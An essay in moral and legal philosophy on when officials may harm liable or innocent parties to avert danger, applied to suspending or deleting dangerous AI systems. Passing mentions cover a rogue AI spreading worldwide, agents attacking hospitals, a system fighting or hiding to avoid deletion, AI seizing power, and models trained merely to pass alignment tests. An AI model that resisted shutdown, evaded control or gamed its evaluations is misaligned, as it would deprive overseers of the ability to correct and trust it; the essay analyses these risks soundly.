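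Thomson has more trouble accounting for people who are merely in the way. Someone who maliciously blocks the exit from a fire is surely liable to defensive harm. If fault makes no difference, a person who has fainted in the doorway is liable too, yet she denies that one may harm innocent people who are only obstructing an escape.

Jeff McMahan's account lies between these two. He holds that a person is liable if she chose to do something that she could foresee might unjustly harm somebody, even if the risk was reasonable. On this account, the driver is liable because she chose to drive knowing that cars occasionally go out of control, while the falling person is not liable because she made no choice. Quong (2013) explains in *Proportionality in Defensive Harm* that the argument rests on fairness, since if somebody has to suffer, it should be the person whose choice created the harm. In *The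 Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan uses the same idea to separate liability from desert. A murderer might deserve to suffer even if his suffering helped nobody, but he is liable to a harm only if it prevents or repairs some other harm.

The usual complaint is that this account lets a small difference in foresight determine who may be killed. Suppose a terrorist has secretly wired a man's phone so that his next call will set off a bomb. McMahan says the caller is not liable, because he had no reason to suspect anything. But a careful driver, whom the account does hold liable, also has very little reason to expect that today's trip will kill somebody. Another complaint is that the pedestrian took a risk too, by walking beside a road, so tossing a coin might be fairer than sacrificing the driver. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, answers by moving the accident to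 a poor village where cars are rare. The villagers took almost no risk by going for a walk, while the driver took a small but real one. This answers the second complaint for the village, but not for a busy city street.

Quong's own account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is that people become liable by treating someone as though he lacked a right he has. The homeowner who takes aim at the murderer's innocent twin is liable, however reasonable her mistake, because she acts as if he had no right to live. The driver is not liable, because the general benefits of careful driving mean that nobody has a right against it. David Clark objects that this account excuses people who wrongly believe that their action endangers nobody. It also excuses people who wrongly believe that they are choosing the lesser evil, because they admit that the victim has a right and think it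 is outweighed. The second gap is a problem here, since many mistaken interveners will have thought they were choosing the lesser evil.

| Account | What makes a person liable | Murderer | Driver | Falling person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Being to blame for an unjust threat | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Responsibility | Choosing to run a foreseeable risk of unjust harm | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
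| Rights violation | Being about to violate a right, at fault or not | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Moral status | Treating somebody as if he lacked a right he has | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |

Quong still thinks that the pedestrian may kill the driver, because people may give their own lives extra weight. Critics ask why this wouldn't also let him trample innocent people to escape a fire. Even if Quong is right, the permission belongs only to the person in danger and perhaps to those close to him. An official protecting strangers cannot rely on it, so she needs either a liable target or a lesser-evil justification.

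Bazargan combines the two. He argues that the driver is liable to substantial harm, but not to death, because she bears so little responsibility for what is happening. Killing her may still be the lesser evil, since the alternative is to let her kill somebody who is not liable to any harm. This seems the most plausible treatment of people who are barely at fault, because it distinguishes the driver from the murderer while still taking her choice to drive into account.

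Ferzan and others think it unfair to hold the driver liable to anything when she did all that morality asked. Bazargan replies with the example of an injured walker who breaks into an empty cabin for bandages. The walker was right to break in, but he still owes the owner for the window, because it would be more unfair to make the owner pay. The example shows that acting rightly does not always exempt a person from paying. It is less clear whether it shows anything about using a grenade against the driver, but most measures against a company cause financial losses rather than deaths.

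### How much a liable target must bear

A person who is liable to harm is liable only to a certain amount of it. Quong imagines that Albert is about to break your finger because you refused to go out with him, and that you can stop him only by killing him. Albert is liable to some force, but not to being killed. Narrow proportionality is the limit on the harm that an intervener may do to a liable person. This limit cannot simply equal the harm the target threatens, because most people think a victim may kill an attacker to escape a violent rape or permanent paralysis.

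On the common view, the more responsible the target is for the threat, the more harm a defender may inflict. Quong illustrates the view's appeal with two versions of a case in which Albert is about to cause a rockslide that will break Betty's leg, and a passer-by can save her only by tackling him. In the first, Albert is lost in thought and has missed a warning sign. In the second, he is waiting to push the rocks down on her out of revenge. It seems that the passer-by may tackle him harder in the second case.

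Quong thinks the difference comes from the right that Albert threatens, which is stronger in the deliberate case. The attacker's degree of responsibility doesn't otherwise matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares Dave, who sets out to mug somebody with no excuse, with Eric, who does the same under mild pressure from others. It would be odd if a victim could use more force against Dave than against Eric.

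That is persuasive about stopping a mugging, since the victim has to stop the whole attack or none of it. But the loss from closing down a product can be split. According to the encyclopedia, McMahan would make the most responsible person bear the full loss only if it cannot be divided. When it can be, it seems fair for an executive who ignored a warning to lose more than a colleague who never saw it.

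The number of people harmed matters much less when those people are liable to the harm. Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, points out that if five or even fifty villains attack one innocent person, each of them is still liable to lethal force. Defenders of this view compare each attacker with the victim separately and never add up the harms to the attackers. This conclusion is hard to accept if the fifty are confused or barely at fault. Bazargan's approach can avoid it, because part of the harm to each of them then needs a lesser-evil justification, and harms that need such a justification are added together.

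### Harming people who are not liable

Geary needed a lesser-evil justification for blowing up Surocco's house because Surocco had not forfeited any rights. In the best-known philosophical example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and an engineer can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one workman. Most people think she may turn it, although the workman has done nothing wrong. They don't think she may kill one person to save one other, and probably not to save two.

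Wide proportionality limits the harm that may be done to people like the workman. McMahan says that this harm must be "substantially less" than the harm prevented. In one of his cases, two murderers are attacking a woman. She can kill both, which gives her a 99% chance of survival but leaves her with a minor injury, or she can disable them harmlessly, which is certain to work but will kill a bystander. She has to kill the murderers, even though the second method is safer for her and kills fewer people, because she may not kill an innocent person to improve her chance of survival by one percentage point.

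Sometimes an innocent person should suffer a small harm so that a liable person is spared a much greater one. McMahan also imagines a victim who can either kill a highly culpable attacker or disable him in a way that gives a bystander a painful bruise. She should disable him, even though this hurts the bystander. Similarly, interrupting service to innocent customers for a day may be better than ruining a reckless company, if the interruption would let the company repair its product.

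Many philosophers also think that harming someone as a means is harder to justify than harming them as a side effect. A ministry that switches off a model knows that customers will lose the service, but their loss does nothing to improve safety. If it cuts them off so that they will pressure the developer, it is using them as a means and needs a much better reason.

Like Surocco, a bystander may be owed something afterwards. In an example from Rodin, a man rushing to save an infant from a cliff edge knocks down a stranger and bruises the stranger's ribs. He is right to do it, but he owes the stranger an apology or compensation, whereas he would owe a villain nothing.

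Whether the stranger may resist is much less settled. Suppose the workman on the side track has a grenade and can kill the engineer before she turns the trolley. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports four positions. Steinhoff thinks the engineer is liable, so the workman may kill her. Quong thinks she isn't liable but that the workman may kill her, at least if doing so does not doom the five. McMahan forbids the killing but would let the workman harmlessly jam the switch. Helen Frowe forbids even that, since she thinks the engineer is morally required to turn the trolley and the workman cannot also be permitted to prevent it. A bystander who stands to lose only money has a weaker case for resisting than someone who is about to die, rather like a homeowner who can claim compensation for a house in the path of a new road but may not stop the bulldozers by force.

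### The hijacked airliner

Germany's parliament tried to write a lesser-evil justification into law after a hijacking in January 2003. An armed man seized an aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The authorities evacuated the city centre. About half an hour after the hijacking began, they realised that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed after getting the telephone call he wanted. The Aviation Security Act of January 2005 let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if it was going to be used to kill people and nothing else would stop it.

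Six people who often flew challenged the provision, and the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared it void. One ground was that the constitution did not allow the federal government to use military weapons in disaster relief. The more famous ground was that shooting down a plane with innocent passengers aboard violated their right to life together with their human dignity. The court held that hijackers would already have taken away the passengers' control over their own lives, and that the state would also treat them as "mere objects" if it killed them to save others.

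Supporters of the law argued that people who board an aircraft consent to being shot down if hijackers take it, which the court called a preposterous fiction. They also argued that the passengers had become part of the weapon. This would in effect make the passengers liable, as Thomson's account makes the falling person liable, and the court held that treating them this way denied their humanity. Supporters also appealed to the state's duty to protect people on the ground, but the state owed protection to the people on board too and could use only constitutional means.

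A better objection is that the passengers would die anyway, so shooting down the plane shortens their lives by only a few minutes. The court answered that the constitution protects every life equally, however little of it remains, and that nobody can usually be sure the passengers are doomed. A pilots' association told the court that fighter jets can get only so close to a suspicious aircraft, so the hijackers' aims usually remain a matter of speculation until the end. A cabin crew association added that messages have to pass from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground, while the situation may change within seconds. The passengers might also intervene, as they possibly did on the fourth aircraft hijacked on 11 September 2001.

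Suppose a hijacked plane has 100 passengers, a crash would kill them and 500 people on the ground, and the minister thinks there is a 90% chance that the hijackers intend to crash. If they don't, the plane will land safely. Shooting it down would, on average, save 450 people on the ground and kill 10 passengers who would have lived. Even if the chance of a crash were only 50%, it would save 250 people and kill 50 who would have lived, the same five-to-one ratio as in the trolley case. Uncertainty therefore makes the decision harder but doesn't rule out shooting, so the court's conclusion has to rest mainly on its first answer, that the state may not make this calculation at all.

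That answer is open to doubt as moral philosophy. The court said the passengers would die "as a means to save others", but their deaths would not help to stop the attack. The air force would have the same reason to shoot down the aircraft if nobody were on board, and the court found that shooting down an empty aircraft would violate neither human dignity nor the right to life. The passengers are in the workman's position, and a lesser-evil justification starts from the fact that they keep their dignity and their rights.

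The ruling is more convincing as a limit on what a law may authorize in advance. Under a statute that permits the killing of innocent passengers, everyone who flies has only conditional protection. The Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament could not make such killings lawful, but it left open how the criminal law would treat a minister who gave the order anyway. The minister might be morally justified and still have to answer for breaking the law.

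The court had no such objection to shooting down an aircraft with only attackers on board, although it held that part of the provision void too, for lack of federal power. It reasoned that attackers can save themselves at any time by turning away or landing, and that if they ignore a warning shot, they are responsible for any remaining doubt about their plans. The court added that the air force should not fire when debris is certain to hurt people in a densely populated area.

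### Measures that would harm almost everybody

Some proposed measures against AI systems would affect far more bystanders than an airliner carries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, considers what the United States might do quickly and alone about a hostile AI system that had spread around the world. One option is to set off nuclear explosions in space, which could damage electronics on the ground through an electromagnetic pulse. The explosions would also cause massive collateral damage, especially to electricity supplies, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack and retaliate. Another option is to shut down the internet, which would severely disrupt essential services.

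Vermeer concludes that the pulse could make sense only against a threat to the existence of humanity or the American government. Even then, whoever used it would have to know that it would not do more harm than the threat itself. If the AI system could survive on shielded machines or restore itself from backups, the pulse would wreck the computers and power grids that people needed to fight it.

Most of the people this measure would harm are people it is meant to save, which makes it easier to justify than killing the workman. Someone facing near-certain death has reason to accept a long blackout. But the blackout would harm patients who depend on hospital equipment much more than other people, and it would also harm people in countries that had no say in the decision. None of these people is liable, so their losses count in full.

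### Developers, staff, investors and operators

A more ordinary case shows how the accounts apply to a company. Suppose a developer's own tests show that its new agent breaks into other organisations' computers, and the chief executive releases it anyway. The agent starts attacking hospitals, and a regulator wants to suspend it at once. The chief executive is liable on all four accounts. She knew of the danger and treated the patients as if they had no right to safety. The company therefore has little ground to complain about losing the product's revenue, although people always bear a company's losses.

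Some philosophers think only people who directly pose a threat can be liable to defensive force, or at least to lethal force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which Annabel makes arrows, Annika dips them in poison and Andy fires them at a victim. It is hard to see why Annika should be safer from defensive force than Andy. An engineer who removed the agent's safeguards, knowing what the tests had found, is in much the same position as Annika.

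She might protest that she was one of hundreds and that the company would have released the agent without her. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, 110 people each pour a litre of water into a bath in which somebody is holding the victim down, and 100 litres are enough to drown him. No single helper makes a difference, yet it seems permissible for the victim to kill one of them if he has to. But those helpers know what the water is for, while an employee who worked on the billing system and never saw the test results has no comparable responsibility, and the regulator should treat her as a bystander.

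Some writers hold that failing to act can also create liability. Sally could easily pull a drowning man from a river, but she refuses because she would get her shoes wet. On this view, she becomes liable to lose a finger if saving him requires it, although she had no duty to give up a finger before she refused. A director who could have delayed the release with one telephone call and didn't bother might likewise have to bear a greater burden than making the call.

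Investors resemble Annabel only if they know what they are paying for. An investor who read the test results and pressed for an early release shares responsibility for the attacks, but a pension fund that owns the shares because they are in an index does not. The fund still has little reason to complain if a suspension lowers the share price, because it accepted the risk of loss when it bought the shares. Seizing the fund's other assets would require proof that it was liable.

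The accounts differ most on an operator who does not know what the system is doing. Suppose a chain of bookshops uses the agent to order stock and does not know that the agent is also using the chain's computers to attack a hospital. On the culpability account, the chain is not liable. On Thomson's account it probably is, because its equipment is about to violate the patients' rights. On Quong's account it is not, because it has not treated anybody as lacking rights. Clark would presumably count this as another case of someone wrongly believing that they endanger nobody.

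On McMahan's account, the answer depends on what the chain could have foreseen. If nobody had ever heard of an agent doing such things, the chain resembles the man with the rigged phone. After the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, an operator that gives an agent wide access to its computers looks more like the driver. Once the regulator has told the chain what is happening, the chain can't claim ignorance if it leaves the agent running.

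The regulator may disconnect the agent on any of these views, because a few days without automatic ordering is a small harm compared with the danger to a hospital. The disagreement matters when the chain seeks compensation. If the chain was not liable, it has a good claim to full compensation, but if it took a foreseeable risk, it should perhaps bear part of the loss, as Bazargan holds for people who are only slightly responsible.

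Customers who use the developer's other services are bystanders, and the regulator has to add up their losses. If 10,000 of them lose $300 each, that is $3 million, and a clinic that relies on the service to read scans may lose something more serious than money. The regulator should therefore suspend only the dangerous agent if it can, or give the clinic time to switch to another service. The customers also have a claim to compensation, which the developer should pay because its recklessness made the suspension necessary.

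### What is owed to the system itself

The discussion so far has treated the AI system as a thing, which an intervener may destroy if the effects on people are acceptable. Some philosophers think future systems may have interests of their own. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) ask whether an intervener could still stop such a system if the law recognised it as a person. They do not propose rights for current language models or recommend building systems that would qualify for them.

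They first set aside corporate persons, since a state that creates a corporation can dissolve it. The difficulty arises only for natural persons, whose rights the state recognises but does not create. They suggest that an AI system might qualify as a natural person if it could reason, govern itself, remain the same individual over time and perhaps feel. It should also be inclined to act morally and able to keep promises. The rest of their argument concerns American law.

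1. Human beings keep their right to life and their right to have governments protect them from AI systems.
2. An AI person would plausibly have a right to continue existing. This would protect it from permanent deletion and from the loss of its stored state or its single identity.
3. Suspending the system with its weights and state intact does not violate that right, because the system still exists and can resume where it stopped.
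4. Suspension does restrict its liberty, but governments already restrict human liberty to protect the public, through quarantine, pre-trial detention and the commitment of dangerous psychiatric patients.
5. Proportionality in law requires the least restrictive means that will achieve a legitimate aim. If suspension is enough to protect people, it passes and deletion fails.

An off-switch, which suspends a system, would be lawful in almost every case where safety required one, subject to some form of review. A kill-switch, which destroys the system, would be much harder to justify. Alexander and Simon compare suspension to dreamless sleep. Unlike a human prisoner, who experiences captivity and loses years of life, a suspended system feels nothing and does not age. They also point out that storing a system is affordable. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released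 model for at least as long as the company exists.

The argument holds even if the system is not liable. A system that went wrong because of a fault in its training might be no more responsible than the person falling down the well. On McMahan's account, it would then keep its rights, so the intervener would have to justify acting as the lesser evil. Suspension would usually meet that test because it is so much less harmful than deletion.

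Alexander and Simon say that a system nobody could align with human morality would probably not qualify as a person under their criteria, so it would have no right against being switched off. Yet such a system might still be conscious. They answer that animal welfare laws already protect animals without making them persons. This suggests that an intervener would still owe the system something, but they do not work out what.

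The more direct objection is that a suspension may never end. If no one finds a way to make the system safe, reviewers may honestly conclude each time that it should stay off, and after fifty years the suspension would be hard to distinguish from deletion. Alexander and Simon accept that permanent suspension is equivalent to deletion. They would require regular reviews at which the government has to justify continuing the suspension, and perhaps public spending on research into restoring suspended systems safely.

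These safeguards make officials less likely to forget about the system, but they cannot guarantee that it will run again. Once there is no realistic prospect of restoring it, the government can no longer defend the suspension as only a restriction of liberty and must show that the danger would justify deletion. Keeping the files is still better than deleting them, because a later discovery might make restoration possible.

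Other critics fear that giving AI systems rights would make them harder to shut down. Alexander and Simon list among these critics the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark. They reply that the critics are thinking of legal procedure, when the harder problem is that a capable system may resist. A system that expects deletion has strong reason to fight or hide, but it would lose much less by accepting suspension if it trusted a legal promise to preserve it and review its case. Rights might therefore make shutdown easier.

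That could be true of a system that reasons about its own survival and believes the promise. But the promise does not help with a system that can pursue its goals only while running, since even a short suspension might defeat them. The critics are also right about the kill-switch. Alexander and Simon concede that their scheme would create legal obstacles to deletion and leave some risk that a restored system would become dangerous again.

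Deletion might still be the lesser evil if thieves were about to steal the stored copy. If the system were innocent and a person, destroying it in that case would resemble turning the trolley toward the workman, and nobody could compensate it afterwards.

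## How sure one must be that the danger is real

People who act before a hearing will sometimes be wrong about the danger. Suppose a man points a pistol at a shopkeeper and says he will kill her. She shoots him dead, and the police then discover that his pistol was a plastic toy. Whether she acted permissibly depends on whether one judges her by the facts, by her evidence or by her beliefs, three standards that the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished.

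A fact-based test permits an act if someone who knew everything relevant could permissibly do it. The shopkeeper fails this test because a toy cannot kill anyone. An evidence-based test permits an act if it is right given how probable the evidence makes each possibility. A belief-based test permits an act if it would be right supposing the person's beliefs were true. The shopkeeper passes the evidence-based and belief-based tests, but small changes to the story give different results.

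| Case | By the facts | By the evidence | By her beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toy looks exactly like a real pistol | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| The toy has a bright orange tip, which she is too frightened to notice | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| She shoots a customer on a wild hunch, and he really was about to kill her | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |

An intervener deciding what to do can only go by the evidence, since nobody can follow an instruction to do whatever the hidden facts require. The facts matter afterwards, because a harmless person who got hurt may have a claim to compensation however reasonable the mistake was. The intervener's beliefs matter mainly to blame. They would be a poor test of whether the action was permissible, because the most paranoid interveners would then have the widest permission to act. Chief Justice Murray's "apparent necessity"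 and Lazar's account of necessity both rest on the evidence.

An intervener should be judged on what she could easily have found out as well as what she knew. McMahan's homeowner, for example, could have questioned the murderer's twin. An official who could have checked the danger with a telephone call, but did not, cannot defend her action by saying that nothing in her file cast doubt on it.

The twin also has a stronger complaint than the man with the toy. Both look like killers but aren't. The man with the toy, however, chose to look like one and could foresee that somebody might shoot him for it. A developer that falsely boasts that its model can black out a city is much like him. A developer whose harmless model happens to resemble a dangerous one is more like the twin.

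### The threshold probability

Few philosophers have tried to say how strong the evidence of danger must be. Larry Alexander pointed out in a 2011 encyclopedia entry that all self-defence is pre-emptive, because it comes before the attack it is meant to prevent. He found that almost none of the large literature on self-defence discusses how probable the attack has to be.

Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a formula. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Four other quantities matter:

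- H is the harm feared.
- r is the share of that harm that acting would avert.
- C is the cost of acting if the danger is real.
- F is the cost of acting if it is not.

If the intervener waits, the expected harm is pH. If she acts and the danger is real, the remaining harm is (1 − r)H and she has also imposed the cost C. If she acts and the danger is not real, she has imposed the cost F for nothing. Acting therefore has the better expected result when

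pH > p[(1 − r)H + C] + (1 − p)F

Collecting the terms in p gives p(F + rH − C) > F, and so

p > F / (F + rH − C)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. The formula applies only when rH is larger than C. Otherwise the action does at least as much harm as it prevents, even when the danger is real, and no amount of evidence could justify it.

Suppose the feared harm is 1,000 units, acting would avert half of it, and acting itself does 50 units of harm whether or not the danger is real. The threshold probability is then 50 / (50 + 500 − 50), or 10%. At that probability, waiting and acting both have an expected harm of 100 units.

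The threshold is more sensitive to some of these figures than to others. If acting would avert only a tenth of the harm, it rises to 50%. If a mistaken intervention would do 200 units of harm, it rises to about 31%. But if the intervener counts only 10 units of C when the target is dangerous, because a dangerous target would be liable for the threat, the threshold falls only to about 9%. It is therefore more important for an intervener to know how well the measure works and how badly it would hurt a harmless target than to judge how guilty the target will be if the suspicion is true.

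The formula compares acting now with waiting, and someone who waits may get another chance to act. H should then be the harm expected if they use any later chance, which may be much smaller than the harm if nobody ever acts. Passing the threshold also doesn't show that a measure is necessary, since a milder one might have a better expected result.

### When most of the suspects are harmless

The probability p is easy to overestimate when real dangers are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 targets are dangerous, and that an inspector has a test that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The expected results are as follows.

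| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged targets, about 15%, are dangerous. The test is fairly good, but there are 99 harmless targets for every dangerous one, so even a low error rate among the harmless targets produces most of the flags. Since 15% is above the 10% threshold, under the formula the inspector should act against all 585, although about 85% of them would never have hurt anybody.

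Many people find this result unacceptable. The 495 harmless targets have done nothing to make themselves liable, and belonging to a group with some dangerous members is not an act. No ordinary court would find against any of them on this evidence, since a civil court usually requires that a claim be more likely true than not, and a criminal court requires far more.

If these harmless targets are not liable, the inspector needs a lesser-evil justification for harming them, and the figures support one only weakly. Acting against everyone flagged averts 90 × 500 = 45,000 units of harm but imposes 495 × 50 = 24,750 units on the harmless targets. This averts less than two units for each unit imposed on them, whereas the engineer in the trolley case saves five people for each one she kills.

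Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reply that waiting also hurts people who are not liable. The victims of the 90 dangerous targets have rights too, and would suffer 45,000 units of harm that the inspector could have averted. Acting causes 29,250 units of harm in total, so the policy still prevents 15,750 more units than it causes. If people don't know in advance whether they will be suspects or victims, they might all sensibly vote for it.

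Quarantine supports this reply. Most people accept that a health officer may isolate travellers who have a 15% chance of carrying a deadly infection, though most of the travellers are well. They would be appalled if she shot the travellers instead. The state can pay isolated travellers for the ten days they lose, using what it saves by preventing an outbreak, but it cannot compensate travellers it has killed. The argument about voting in advance also fails when the suspects all come from one unpopular minority and the people protected come from everyone else.

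The formula can accommodate part of the objection by giving extra weight to harm that falls on people who are not liable. If the inspector counts that harm five times, roughly in line with the trolley case, F rises from 50 to 250 and the threshold rises from 10% to about 36%, so she could no longer act on a single flag. Defenders of rights may object that this still treats a right as a large number that a larger one can outweigh. That seems tolerable for a short suspension of a business but much less so for killing, where it is reasonable to demand good evidence about the particular person as well as a favourable sum.

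In *Moral Reasoning and Action in War*, Underwood (2019), an American army officer who fought in Iraq, looks for a way between the two positions. He holds that when somebody must suffer, the harm should go to whoever bears the most responsibility for the situation, and he adapts this idea to decision theory for soldiers who are unsure of the facts. His view would presumably count against the inspector's policy, because most of the harm goes to targets who bear no responsibility.

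Before settling that dispute, the inspector should test the 585 again. If a second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it will flag 81 of the 90 dangerous targets and only about 25 of the 495 harmless ones. A target flagged twice is therefore about 77% likely to be dangerous. Acting only against those targets produces a net gain of about 35,200 units, more than double the gain from acting on one flag, although it lets nine dangerous targets go. Even if harm to harmless targets counts five times as much, 77% is well above the threshold.

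The improvement depends on the second test being independent. Another official who reads the same file and trusts the same informant will mostly repeat the first official's mistakes. The second test must also be quick enough, since one that takes a month is no help against a danger two days away.

### Catastrophes and tiny probabilities

The formula sets the threshold too low when the feared harm is enormous. If H is a billion units and the other figures are unchanged, the threshold falls to one in ten million. Hardly any allegation is so implausible that one can confidently give it a lower probability than that, so the formula would apparently allow an intervener who fears the end of civilisation to suspend almost anyone.

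One problem is that F does not stay at 50. Someone who is allowed to suspend one company on a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster is allowed to suspend practically every company, which would itself be a catastrophe. Also, a laboratory that has a tiny chance of causing a disaster may have a similar chance of preventing one, and the calculation has to include both.

Drastic measures can also bring about the kind of disaster they are supposed to prevent. Suppose acting has a probability q of causing a catastrophe as bad as the one feared, whether or not the original danger was real. Leaving aside smaller costs, C and F are then both qH, and the threshold becomes

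p > q / r

The required probability no longer depends on H, because the intervention puts just as much at stake as the original danger. If bombing a foreign data centre has a one in 1,000 chance of starting such a catastrophe and would avert half of the original danger, the probability of that danger must exceed one in 500. Vermeer's nuclear explosions in space would require a much higher probability than a suspension would, because another nuclear power might mistake them for an attack.

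For a measure that imposes little burden and can be reversed, q may be close to zero, so the original problem remains. The best answer is probably that such small estimates are unreliable. People can roughly tell a 10% chance from a 20% chance, but hardly anyone can tell one in ten million from one in ten billion. At that level, the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far larger than the probability the reasoning produced. Instead of multiplying a guess by a huge harm, an intervener should have specific evidence that the danger is well above that posed by a target chosen at random.

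The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy, deals with the same kind of uncertainty. A well-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This is hard to dispute because it rules out one bad excuse for delay while still requiring governments to consider the cost of acting.

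Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, so an activity must stop until someone shows it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such a rule forbids every course of action, including the precaution. Banning a pesticide may cause hunger, and shutting down a power station may leave a hospital without power. If the intervener must also prove that her own action is safe, the principle gives her no guidance.

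A more modest version avoids this objection. When nobody can estimate the probabilities, there is still a reason to act if the worst result of acting is plainly much less bad than the worst result of waiting. This favours suspending a suspicious AI model for a week, provided hospitals do not rely on it. It does not support an air raid on a nuclear power, because the worst result would be nuclear war.

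### How well officials have predicted danger

The invented figure of 15% is close to a real one. New York State kept a prisoner named Johnnie Baxstrom in a hospital for the criminally insane after his maximum sentence had run out. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the United States Supreme Court held that the procedure used to keep him there had denied him the equal protection of the law. The state then had to move nearly 1,000 patients in his position to ordinary mental hospitals, and many of them later went home. This gave researchers a rare chance to see how people the state had held as dangerous would behave.

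In a sample of 98 patients whom the hospitals released into the community, 14 became violent and the other 84 (about 86%) had no recorded violence. The researchers counted only violence against people, such as assault, robbery and homicide, whether it led to an arrest or a return to hospital.

This is weaker evidence than it looks for the general claim that officials exaggerate danger. The patients were mostly middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in such institutions, so some may have been more dangerous when they first went in. The hospitals presumably also released the patients who worried them least. Even so, the state had confined these people because it thought an ordinary hospital could not hold them safely.

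The researchers then tried to identify the 14 violent patients. They scored each patient from 0 to 15 on his criminal record, including juvenile offences and convictions for violence. The high-risk group was the 36 patients who were under 50 and scored at least 5. Of these, 11 became violent, compared with 3 of the other 62. Detaining the high-risk group would have stopped nearly 80% of the patients who became violent, but it would also have locked up 25 people who would not have hurt anyone.

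If every mistake counts equally, releasing everyone is the better policy, because it makes 14 mistakes and detaining the high-risk group makes 28. But most people would say a violent attack is worse than a needless detention. If missing an attacker is more than about 2.3 times as bad as detaining someone needlessly, it is better to detain the group. Choosing that ratio takes more than statistics, and the right choice surely depends on whether detention lasts a week or the rest of a patient's life. The researchers also chose their dividing lines after seeing how these patients had behaved, so the same rule would probably do worse with new patients.

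Later findings are mixed. The magazine Reason cites studies of people whom American states referred for indefinite confinement as sex offenders but, for technical reasons, released or never confined. Between about 3% and 11% reoffended. A review that Florida commissioned of its programme in 2013 concluded that the false-positive rate appeared high. Sexual offences often go unreported, so the true reoffending rates may be higher, but most of these predictions would be correct only if the rates were several times higher.

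Clinicians can still do better than guess. Among Californian patients whom the authorities had confined for an extra 180 days as dangerous, 61% physically assaulted someone over the next one to five years, compared with 26% of a similar group who had received only a 14-day order. The difference did not appear in the first year. This is a problem for emergency action, which relies on short-term predictions of violence, and it counts against the view of some American lawyers that such predictions are more reliable than long-term ones.

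Military officers usually have less time than a psychiatrist to judge whether a danger is real, though they have more equipment. On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Three days later, the American military was looking for a second bomber who, according to its intelligence, might use a white Toyota Corolla. Analysts followed one for about eight hours, watched men load containers into it, and took the containers for explosives. A drone then fired a missile at the car in the courtyard of a house.

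The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation and was bringing home containers of water. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called the strike "righteous". On 17 September, the military admitted it was a mistake.

The white Corolla was poor evidence because it is one of the most common cars in Kabul. Nearly everything else the analysts saw, such as Ahmadi's stops and his careful handling of the containers, looked suspicious only to people who already suspected him. Because the analysts relied on the same initial assumption throughout the eight hours of surveillance, their observations did not independently test it, though they seemed to. The inspector general of the US Air Force later found that confirmation bias had contributed to the mistake, though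 he found no violation of the law of war.

A mistaken strike would also do far more harm than the officers supposed. They did not know that children were there, although the inspector general found that the video showed one about two minutes before the launch. Even if they had known about the whole family, the unweighted formula would have set an alarmingly low threshold. Suppose a second bomb would have killed 180 people, and a successful strike would have prevented all of those deaths while killing nine relatives who were not liable. A mistaken strike would have killed ten people who were not liable. The threshold is then 10 / (10 + 180 − 9), or about 5.5%. Giving five times the weight to the deaths of non-liable people killed by the strike raises it to about 27%. The officers were following the wrong car, but they apparently thought the probability that they had the right target was far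 above either figure.

States have made similar mistakes about whole countries, as the American and British governments did about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. In these cases the officials had plenty of information, but nobody whose job was to argue that the target was harmless changed the decision. A court would routinely have heard from such a person.

### What anyone can know about danger from AI

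AI systems pose a harder problem than patients or drivers, because there is no group of past cases from which to take a base rate. Estimates of the overall danger vary widely. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the main method of training chatbots on human feedback, says the risk that AI systems seize power is perhaps as high as 50% without significant extra precautions (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

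*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal, attacks the practice of assigning probabilities to catastrophe. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of doom, want forecasters to spell out how the disaster would happen and what each figure assumes. They doubt that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were acting of their own volition, but they accept that software can do terrible damage without it. When the aim is to stop the software, the second point matters more.

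An official could not use Christiano's figure even if she accepted it, because it covers everything that developers might do if they pressed ahead without much more care. She needs the probability that this particular system will cause serious harm before a judge can hear the case, and for nearly every system that is bound to be much lower. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even the people most worried about extreme risks from AI mostly expect them in a few years rather than a few months. Someone can therefore believe that the world is in great danger and still think that nobody has grounds to raid a data centre this week.

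The natural way to estimate that probability would be to test the particular system. But Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developers intend, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

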